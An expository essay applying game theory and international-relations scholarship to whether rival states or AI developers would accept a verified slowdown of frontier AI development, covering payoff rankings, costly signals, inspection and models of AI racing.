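# How rivals in an AI race judge whether the other would accept a verified slowdown

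## What has to be known about a rival before slowing down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A pause is a full halt to that work, and a slowdown is any reduction in its pace. Governments and AI developers often say they would accept one or the other if their rivals did the same. Neither side can safely rely on a promise alone, so a serious proposal also needs verification, which is a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to the limit, such as inspections or monitoring of data centres. A verified slowdown is an agreed limit on frontier development that includes such checks.

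Suppose two parties, A and B, are considering a slowdown. They might be the governments of the United States and China, or two companies. Both would rather pause together than race each other, but they may still race. A can count B's data centres, but it can't observe how B ranks the possible outcomes, and if B would use A's restraint to pull ahead, A's pause is a mistake. B has the same worry about A. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly in wars and arms races. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) trace it back to Thucydides, who counted fear among the motives for war. They call its source mistrust, by which they mean uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities.

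### Four outcomes and three kinds of rival

If each party can only pause or race, there are four outcomes. The letters below are the traditional ones for what each outcome is worth to A: reward (R), sucker's payoff (S), temptation (T) and punishment (P).

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R (both pause) | S (A pauses alone) |
| A races | T (A races alone) | P (both race) |

B has four payoffs of its own and may rank them differently from A. An actor's ranking is its valuation. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) set out which rankings leave room for cooperation between states with no government above them, and three of his cases matter here.

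In a prisoner's dilemma, the ranking is T > R > P > S. A rival with this ranking likes racing alone best, but prefers a joint pause to a joint race. It will therefore accept a pause offer readily, and even with some sincerity. But it does better by racing whatever A does, since T beats R if A pauses and P beats S if A races, so it will keep racing in secret if no one is monitoring it.

The assurance game has the ranking R > T > P > S. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts his companions goes after the rabbit. Similarly, a rival with this ranking accepts a pause offer and complies if it expects A to comply. Otherwise, it races.

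In deadlock, a party prefers the joint race to the joint pause (P > R). Oye gives the Cold War as an example, arguing that if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred arms racing to arms control, conflict was inevitable and talk of cooperation was meaningless. A deadlocked rival either turns the offer down or signs an agreement it expects to evade, since it would still benefit from A's restraint.

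A willing rival has the assurance ranking, meaning that it prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. An unwilling rival races whatever the other side does, because its preferences are those of either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Inspectors can persuade a rival in a prisoner's dilemma to pause by ensuring that it never gets to race alone for long, but they can't persuade a deadlocked rival, which would rather both sides raced than both paused.

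Oye passes on the advice of the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued nearly the opposite about war. Suppose two states must divide $100, or can pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. Such divisions always exist when both sides lose something by fighting, provided that the stakes can be divided and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

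If racing to build frontier AI is costly or dangerous for both parties, Fearon's reasoning implies that some agreement would be better for both than the race. A party that is behind may refuse a freeze at present levels but accept a slowdown in which the leader gives up more, so its refusal is weaker evidence of deadlock than it seems. The reasoning also assumes that the stakes can be divided, and they may not be if the first party to build a decisive system would take everything. Fearon thought truly indivisible issues were rare, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another.

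### How much confidence a pause requires

Let A believe with probability p that B is willing and will pause, and with probability 1 − p that B will race. Pausing is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Pausing is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A gains by having paused alongside a willing rival, weighted by the chance of meeting one. On the right is what A loses by having paused in front of a rival that races. As long as R exceeds T, the inequality rearranges to

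p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Worth to A | Base case | With early warning | With a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A races alone (T) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Both race (P) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A pauses alone (S) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Least p at which pausing pays | 0.67 | 0.33 | none |

In the base case, the threshold is 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. Even though A prefers a joint pause to the other three outcomes, it should pause only if it thinks B is at least twice as likely to pause as to race.

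If A has early warning, it learns quickly that B is racing and resumes its own work before it has lost much, so pausing alone is worth 3 instead of 0. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), about 0.33. Monitoring has halved the trust A needs in order to pause, but A knows no more about B's intentions than it did before.

When T is 12, the obstacle is A's own valuation. R − T is −2, so no value of p satisfies the inequality, and A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. Detection can change this by lowering T. Suppose that with probability d B catches A racing in time to resume, after which both get the joint-race payoff of 4. Racing alone is then worth 12 − 8d, which is less than the 10 from a joint pause once d exceeds 0.25. At d = 0.5, T is back to 8. If A's monitors are as good as B's, the same d raises S from 0 to 2, and the threshold for p is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

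Whether T is nearer 8 or 12 depends largely on a technical judgement. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds human cognitive performance) from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that the usual case against a moratorium assumes a prisoner's dilemma. That assumption holds only while the expected harm from losing control of the AI is smaller than the benefit of winning. Unlike a missile, which mainly threatens the adversary, an AI system beyond human control also threatens its developer, so racing while the rival pauses can be worth less than pausing together.

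Suppose, in the invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 12 and a loss of control −8. A party that puts the chance of losing control at one in five values racing alone at 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8 = 8, which places it in an assurance game. If a party puts the chance below one in ten, it values racing alone above 10 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. (The same danger would also lower P and S, but they are held fixed here to isolate T.) So two governments that want the same things can be different kinds of rival because their engineers disagree about the risk. According to the essay, though, present investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

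The p in the formula has to be the probability that B will actually pause, and even a willing B may race out of fear of A. Acemoglu and Wolitzky express the same threshold as a maximum level of mistrust. With payoffs of 1 for joint peace, 0 for joint conflict, g for attacking alone and −l for being attacked alone, they find that peace can hold only if each side's mistrust is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). In the base case this maximum is one third, the complement of 0.67. Both parties must meet this condition. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is willing to pause, but B is only 50 per cent sure of A. B will race, and A, who knows of B's doubts, will expect this and race too. Even when both meet the condition, a joint race remains a possible equilibrium, because each party does best to race if it expects the other to.

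A can be less sure that B is willing to pause if the two move in turn. If A pauses first and B can see this before choosing, a willing B will pause too, while B would race if A raced. A therefore compares an expected payoff of 10p from pausing with 4 from racing, so p = 0.4 is enough. This result depends on B seeing A's choice correctly. If B mistakes a real pause for a race one time in ten, p must be at least about 0.44.

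### Valuation, resolve and capability

The single number p stands in for several things that A does not know. The first is B's valuation, which determines whether B would keep a pause at all. The second is B's capability, meaning how advanced its systems are and how fast it could go, which affects the size of the payoffs. A loses little by pausing alone if B is two years behind, but may lose a great deal if B is its equal. The third is B's resolve, meaning the losses and risk it will accept before giving way. This matters when a race drags on and A has to judge how long B would continue.

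Resolve matters most in the game that Oye and others call Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other. The ranking is T > R > S > P, so the worst outcome for each party is that both race. Each would slow down if it were sure that the other would not, but wants the other to believe it will never slow down.

All this is private information if B knows it about itself and A does not. Fearon's central point is that ignorance alone does little to explain why parties fight, because parties that both want to avoid a damaging fight could tell each other what they know. They may not do so honestly because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. In the case of a pause, B can have reason to overstate its willingness or to understate it. An unwilling B gains if A stops, so it has good reason to promise restraint. So does a willing B that has decided, out of fear, to race, since in the base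 case it gets 8 if A pauses and 4 if A does not. But when the two negotiate terms, even a B that badly wants a pause benefits from claiming that it would race for as long as it takes, because a reluctant partner extracts more concessions. A therefore may not be able to tell from what B says whether B would accept a pause.

Capability is no easier to disclose. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about even odds if it attacked at once. Better information might have made Russia more willing to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces, and Japan could not reveal how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

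Fearon also proved a result about cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. In his bargaining model, one state makes a demand of another, which alone knows how much it would lose by fighting and can first announce anything it likes. If the announcement is cheap talk, then in any equilibrium where the first state does not choose at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears. This is because if some announcement led to a smaller demand, the second state would make it however much it stood to lose by fighting. Something like this happened in July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but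 it had little effect on what German leaders believed.

An act can be stronger evidence that a rival is willing to slow down if an unwilling rival would lose too much by copying it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such costly signals can reassure when trustworthy players will take greater risks to achieve mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

### Certainty about the rival is not enough

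Some agreements would fail even if A could read B's mind. A commitment problem exists when both sides want an agreement now and it fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. They understand each other perfectly, but without a sheriff, neither can bind himself to leave the other alone. Repetition does not help, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate in the next round. If both parties have the payoffs in the "larger prize" column above, they are in the same situation. Both prefer 10 to 4 and neither is uncertain about anything, yet both race.

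An expected shift in power can create the problem even when present payoffs do not. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state would gladly promise a declining one moderation, but both know that once it is stronger, it will press for whatever its new strength can win. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ the weight that both put on the next period relative to the present one. When δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², the declining state prefers to fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if its rival offers to concede everything in the first period.

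A pause could fail in the same way. Suppose its terms let B keep buying chips, so that B could return to the frontier faster each year, and B's payoff from racing alone rises from 8 to 12 in the third year. Even if B is sincere when it signs, A may decline because it can foresee the third year as well as B can.

Fearon insisted that the informational and commitment problems are distinct mechanisms, and they have different remedies. Evidence such as costly signals, disclosure, or a record of conduct can reduce doubt about B's valuation. A commitment problem requires changing what B stands to gain later, through detection followed by a response, an outside enforcer, or a cap on chips. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. The LessWrong post *Will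 competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to the approach of superintelligence and holds that the commitment problem contributes more to the danger. But the post is about pre-emptive war, and the relative importance of the two problems could differ for a pause, where an unwilling party can cheat without using force.

In practice the two problems interfere with each other. Inspection is the natural way to address B's temptation to cheat later, but it also exposes B's present capability, which B may have honest reasons to hide. If B refuses inspectors, A cannot easily tell whether B plans to race in secret or, like Japan in 1904, is protecting knowledge that would lose its value once the other side had it.

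## Theory: which signals separate a willing rival from an unwilling one

An unwilling rival can promise to pause as easily as a willing one, and both gain if A believes the promise, so A should be about as doubtful after hearing it as before. Talk still helps parties that already trust each other, because they have to agree on a date and a limit.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal in his sense gets its meaning from convention, as a diplomatic note does, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest party. An index is a statement or act that observers believe is tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions, so it carries some evidence in itself. A government's announcement that its laboratories have stopped training is a signal, while its data centres' electricity use is an index,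 because a large training run needs a lot of power. But a government that knows its rival is monitoring that electricity use can move the training elsewhere, which makes the index misleading. Later writers tend to call both kinds signals and ask what a liar would lose by sending each one.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. An actor sinks costs when it immediately gives up something it can't recover, such as the money a state spends mobilising troops. A developer that leaves a training cluster idle for three months sinks costs, since it loses that work whether or not it races afterwards. An actor ties its hands when it arranges to be penalised later if it breaks its word. Fearon's main example is audience costs, the punishment a leader suffers at home for failing to follow through on a public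 commitment. A government would tie its hands by passing a law that requires frontier training to halt once inspectors certify that the rival has stopped. A government that meant to halt anyway would lose little by passing the law, but one that planned to race would have to repeal it or openly defy it.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Sunk costs don't change B's later incentives, so they can only reveal what B already wanted. Tied hands also change what B will want to do later, so they matter for commitment problems as well as for doubts about B's valuation.

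Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the actor incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the actor does later. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, shown here with AI examples.

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: idling a cluster | Reducible costs: a deposit that the actor recovers by keeping the pause |
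| Paid later | Installment costs: funding inspectors for years | Tied hands: a law that triggers a halt |

Most real acts combine more than one kind of cost. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Installment costs have their own weakness, since the actor may stop paying them.

### When a unilateral hold is informative

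Suppose B unilaterally halts frontier training for three months, much as Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. Suppose also that the halt leaves a willing B worse off by 2 and an unwilling B worse off by 5. Both lose three months of progress, but the unwilling B values being ahead more, while a willing B that fears losing control of its systems sees some of the delay as a benefit.

If holding sets a willing B back by 2 and an unwilling B by 5, and convincing A is worth 4 to either, the willing B gains 2 overall by holding and the unwilling B would lose 1. Only the willing B holds, so A can tell the two apart. Game theorists call this separation. If convincing A is instead worth 6 to the unwilling B, it gains 1 by holding too. Both kinds then hold, so A can't tell which kind B is, which is called pooling.

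A longer hold can restore the difference. If losses grow in proportion to time, a willing B loses 0.67 each month and an unwilling B loses 1.67. An unwilling B that values convincing A at 6 will hold for at most 3.6 months, while a willing B that values it at 4 can hold for six, so a hold of four or five months separates them. But if the unwilling B values convincing A at 12, it will hold for up to 7.2 months, longer than the willing B can, so no length of hold separates them. In general, some length of hold will separate the two only if the unwilling B values convincing A less than 2.5 times as much as the willing B does, because the unwilling B loses 2.5 times as much each month.

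Convincing A to pause will often be worth more to an unwilling rival than to a willing one. In the payoffs used earlier, a joint race was worth 4 and a joint pause 10, so a willing B gains 6 if it persuades A to pause. An unwilling B that values racing alone at 12 gains 8. Monitoring during the pause narrows this gap, because a rival that expects A to catch it early has less to gain from deceiving A.

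A signal can also separate willing rivals from unwilling ones only partially. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be willing or unwilling, and expects a willing B to hold for certain and an unwilling B to hold half the time. After seeing B hold, A should put the probability that B is willing at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. This is the same confidence that A needed in the earlier base case for pausing to be worthwhile.

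### Kydd's reassurance model

In these examples only A is in doubt. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models two parties who are each unsure of the other and can start with something smaller than the full agreement. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs. Each party is either benign, ranking the outcomes as in an assurance game, or hostile, ranking them as in a prisoner's dilemma.

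| | Both cooperate | It defects alone | Both defect | It cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The game has two rounds. In the first, both parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate, with stakes α times the full stakes, where α can be below or above 1. Each party then sees the other's choice and updates its trust, t, the probability that the other is benign. In the second round, they choose again at full stakes. Without the first round, a benign party would cooperate only if t were at least 0.5.

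Suppose t is lower than that, and consider whether the first round could reveal who is benign. A benign party that cooperates expects t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α, because it either finds a benign partner and cooperates twice or loses α to a hostile one. If it defects, it expects only tα, because a benign partner will take it for hostile and defect in the second round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

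α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A hostile party that defects at once expects 2tα. If it cooperates first so that it can exploit a benign partner later, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. It prefers to defect at once if

α ≥ 2t.

When α lies between these limits, benign parties cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not. At t = 0.2, the first step must be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the full agreement. If the step is smaller, hostile parties sometimes cooperate to win trust they mean to abuse. If it is larger, benign parties are too afraid to take it.

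The upper limit exceeds the lower one at any positive level of trust, so Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The result rests on the plausible premise that both types lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up something it wants by cooperating. But the gap between the limits, 4t²/(1 − 2t), shrinks quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.05 the first step must be worth between 10 and 11 per cent of the full agreement, and two governments that barely trust each other are unlikely to know each other's payoffs that precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, low initial trust reduced cooperation between benign players.

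The first step also has to concern the issue on which the states need reassurance. Kydd suggested that states might begin with a trade treaty and move on to a security treaty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, objects that two states' goals can be compatible on one issue and incompatible on another. By the same reasoning, a rival that cooperates on keeping AI out of nuclear command may still be unwilling to stop frontier training. A short joint limit on large training runs would be better evidence that it would accept a slowdown.

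### The conflict between resolve and reassurance

A has to convince B both that A will pause if B does and that A will resume racing if B cheats. If B doubts that A would resume, B may cheat. If B thinks A will race whatever happens, B has no reason to stop. Yoder recalls Schelling's point that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the speaker can be trusted not to shoot someone who stops.

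Acts that prove A would race can make its offer to pause less believable. When A buys more chips or tightens export controls on B, it shows it is prepared for a long race, but an unwilling A would do the same. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.67 chance that A is willing. If an unwilling A would certainly tighten controls and a willing A would do so half the time, B should lower its estimate to 0.5 when the controls tighten. In the base case, B would then no longer be confident enough to pause.

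Yoder argues that resolve is usually easier to prove than restraint because the acts that prove resolve often benefit an honest sender. Chips that show A is ready to race also help it race. Giving up chips would reassure B, but it would leave A more exposed to B and to third parties, even if A is willing to slow down. Tying hands also works less well for promises of restraint, since a hawkish public may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but not one who breaks a promise to an adversary. We should therefore expect willing rivals to look less willing than they are.

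Changes in power make a rival's intentions harder to judge. Yoder notes that a rising state with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak and show those aims later. In the early 2000s, American observers could learn little from China's cooperation with US-led institutions, because even a hostile China would have cooperated to avoid containment while its economy grew. Similarly, a rival that is behind in AI but catching up might accept a limit now and abandon it after drawing level. A rising state can also explain away unwelcome behaviour. China can attribute its assertiveness in the South China Sea to national identity, which matters little to Washington, rather than to control of trade routes. A government building data centres can likewise say that they are for commercial services.

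A can reduce the conflict by making its readiness to race visibly conditional. The law that triggers a halt could also lift the halt if inspectors find that B is training. A could also buy chips and store them under a seal that B's inspectors check, which would let A resume quickly but not use the chips unnoticed. Some conflict would remain, because a large reserve makes a breakout by A more dangerous for B.

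### Pause offers as tests

A can also learn about B by making an offer. B's response will depend on which of the three rankings described earlier it holds and on the inspection included in the offer.

| Offer | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without inspection | Accepts, complies if it trusts A | Accepts, races in secret | Accepts, races in secret |
| Pause with strong inspection | Accepts, complies | Accepts, complies | Refuses |

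A learns almost nothing if the rival accepts the first offer. If the rival accepts the second, A still can't tell whether the rival's preferences are those of an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but A no longer needs to know, because the rival would comply either way.

The more an unwilling rival gains by signing in order to cheat, the stronger the inspection must be. Suppose a deadlocked B values racing alone at 12, a joint race at 4 and a joint pause at 2. Signing lowers its payoff by 3, because it has to hide its project and admit inspectors who may see other things. If A catches it in time with probability d, B expects 12 − 8d − 3 from signing and cheating, against 4 from refusing. B therefore signs whenever d is below 0.625, and under inspection that weak, A should expect acceptances from rivals that intend to cheat. Without the loss of 3, B would sign at any d below 1.

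When B refuses strong inspection, a counter-offer can help A judge whether B is deadlocked, wants better terms or needs to protect secrets. If B rejects foreign inspectors on site but proposes sealed power meters or neutral-country inspectors that would catch cheating about as reliably, it probably objected to exposing its secrets. If each of B's proposals lowers the chance of detection, A should suspect that B wants room to cheat. A deadlocked B could also keep making reasonable counter-offers to gain time, so A learns more if the offer has a deadline.

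The reward for accepting also affects how much A learns from B's acceptance. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, a modelling article on foreign policy, finds a tension between inducing cooperation in the short term and building trust in the long term. If A rewards every cooperative act generously, even a hostile B will cooperate, and A learns less about it. Yoder describes two ways for a declining state to learn more about a rival. It can maintain limited containment whatever the rival does, which makes pretending to cooperate less rewarding, or it can withdraw from a region and see how the rival behaves without the constraint. In an AI race, A might keep a few export controls after B accepts, or relax one for a time and watch what B does with the chips. Keeping controls may also discourage a willing B, which has to expect some opposition even if it is sincere.

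### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

A willing B may refuse inspection because A could misuse what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse this problem with an example about war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2 but doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't guess where to launch a sneak attack, because it would lose more if it guessed wrong than it would gain if it guessed right, but it would attack if it had the inspectors' report. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little for a strong country 2 to accept, and they fight.

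DiGiovanni and Clifton then let each side submit a commitment device, a binding rule that can depend on the other side's rule. Country 2's device might disclose everything only if country 1's device commits country 1 to a fair division and no sneak attack. They prove that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every type of player at least as much as it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. If a party submits a different device, the others punish it and disclose nothing to it.

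In a pause, A's harshest punishment may be to race. The theorem covers a joint pause with a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, because that rival gets 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. It doesn't cover a joint pause with a deadlocked rival, which gets 2 if both pause and 4 if both race. Conditional disclosure can therefore remove an honest reason to refuse inspection, but it can't make a deadlocked rival willing to pause.

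The theorem has demanding conditions. The parties must be able to make binding commitments that depend on one another's commitments. Disclosure must be verifiable, so that no party can pass for a type it isn't. Each party must also be able to reveal its exact type to those it chooses and nothing to the rest. Finally, the parties must have the same prior beliefs about types and share a trustworthy source of random numbers.

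To show how such devices might work, DiGiovanni and Clifton design computer programs that simulate one another and cooperate with those that cooperate. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which prevents an endless loop of simulations. Cheating then gains at most ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of it when ε is 0.01. But a party would have to prove that the code it shares is the code that governs its behaviour, and the code might give away secrets. They suggest letting copies of AI agents examine each other in a sealed box that erases its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present institution or AI system has the transparency they assume. Governments could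 approximate the idea by exchanging inspections in stages, each starting only after the other side has accepted limits on how it may use the results.

### Which signals are credible for AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds of cost to AI. It lists policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models as examples of tying hands. Its sunk costs include licensing rules and investment in testing facilities, its installment costs include continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres, and its reducible costs include more interpretable models. The brief treats all four kinds of signal as potentially credible because the sender would lose something by failing to follow through, but it warns that audiences can misread them and that transparency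 may conflict with privacy and security.

Many of these acts would not separate a willing rival from an unwilling one, because CSET is writing about AI policy in general. A company that intends to race also benefits from testing facilities and interpretable models, since they help it build better products. Chip accounting is better evidence of willingness to pause, because it hardly burdens a party that means to comply but seriously hinders one that needs hidden chips.

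*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the harder problem of how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all rivals. Patell and Guest think signals based on sunk or installment costs would fail. An aggressive United States would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it would also gain the chance to dominate, so it would send any such signal that a restrained one would. They also consider tied hands too weak on their own, because voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion.

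Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment, although the assets would have to be worth more than dominance. The strongest reassurance would come from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act impossible. For example, American AI systems might lack the relevant capabilities or refuse to use them no matter who asked. But rivals would have to verify both how the known systems behave and that no secret ones exist, and Patell and Guest consider each very difficult. They therefore favour combining several weaker measures, including diplomacy and rules about sovereignty in the documents that define how AI systems should behave. These may be enough if rivals already doubt that AI can bring dominance, or that the United States would abuse it.

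Kydd's model helps explain pessimism about early signals. At t = 0.2, a hostile party reveals itself only if the first step is worth at least 40 per cent of the final stakes. If the final stakes are permanent dominance, any three-month hold falls far below that threshold.

A verified pause is an easier case in one respect, because neither side gains a decisive advantage while it holds. Each can therefore still punish the other with penalties that a dominant state could ignore. But Patell and Guest also note that intentions change as officials are replaced or as power comes within reach. A unilateral hold is evidence about the leaders who ordered it, while inspections that continue under their successors give A fresh evidence about what B is doing.

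## Theory: racing while in doubt about the rival

Signals and offers take time to work, and both sides usually keep building in the meantime. How much they lose by continuing depends on the payoffs, which theorists dispute. The familiar argument against a pause treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and four works from 2025 and 2026 test it by specifying the payoffs. In one, a halt can serve each state's own interest, while in another, no disaster is large enough to deter anyone from racing.

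### Four sets of payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AGI, which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. In the model, one of the two is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. At equal paces each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

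When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected value and pays c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 2. So despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not hold that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma. But in their model it always pays to answer acceleration with acceleration, because once the rival has accelerated, both countries pay c anyway.

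The expected date of AGI matters too. In a second version the countries choose in every round, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability n, and until it arrives they earn ordinary returns from AI. The baseline is then stable if it earns more per round than accelerating alone does, by a margin of at least

((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

If the bracket equals 1, the margin is 1 when n is 0.5 but only 0.11 when n is 0.9. So a rival that thinks AGI is far off is easier to hold to a slower pace than one that expects it soon, as long as going faster doesn't also bring better ordinary returns.

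In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race to superintelligence and find a halt more feasible. They value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides lose C, which can be greater than 1. A state that races and wins loses control 15 per cent of the time, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses is slower but never loses control. It can still win, so a pause in this model amounts to a slow and perfectly safe way of building superintelligence.

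Two evenly matched states are in a race where the winner takes everything (W = 1). With little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.5, so the state will keep to a joint pause if C is at least about 1.6. If its rival races, the state will pause only if C is at least about 8.9. Between those values, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

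When one side is ahead, the two sides have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both went at the same pace. Once C reaches about 1.4, the leader will pause even if its rival races, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. If both put C at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, so two states with the same fears can be different kinds of rival merely because one is behind.

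Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived C has been rising since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Most of this evidence is cheap talk, though they also cite the founding of government safety institutes. They concede that competition still dominates.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (August 2026) sets the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at 0. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. With q as the chance of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is less than 0, which makes the game an assurance game, when

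q > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, q has to exceed only 1 per cent. The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. That would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

The post also points out that the formula doesn't contain the harm from losing the race, so fear of losing doesn't change the type of game. It does increase the trust that a pause requires, because crossing the line only makes a pause possible and a party still has to decide whether to trust its rival. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the belief threshold derived earlier becomes (1 − q)W/(qD). With D = 9W and q at 10 per cent, the threshold is 1, so a party should pause only if it is certain that its rival will.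 With q at 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.44, but it rises to 0.62 if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the bleakest conclusion, that developers may race even when they expect to lose by it. A developer that deploys AGI first pays an investment I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize V, and otherwise everyone loses D. If the winner takes all, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower gets −(1 − π)D, because it suffers the same disaster. Leading therefore beats following whenever πV > I, regardless of D. But deploying first has a positive expected value only if πV > I + (1 − π)D. When πV lies between these two limits, developers race at an expected loss, and Tan calls this range the suicide region.

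Let π = 0.8, V = 5, D = 20 and I = 1. Leading is worth −1 and following is worth −4, so each developer tries to lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If its rival waits, a developer in the suicide region would therefore rather wait too than deploy alone, which is the ranking of an assurance game. Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy, so D drops out of the comparison.

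Tan expects little from voluntary pause agreements and would rather make the leader privately liable for a disaster. In a winner-takes-all race, the formulas imply a liability as large as the shared loss. But Tan thinks reliable monitoring could also help, because a leader who knew that its rival could not deploy for a long time could again take the disaster into account.

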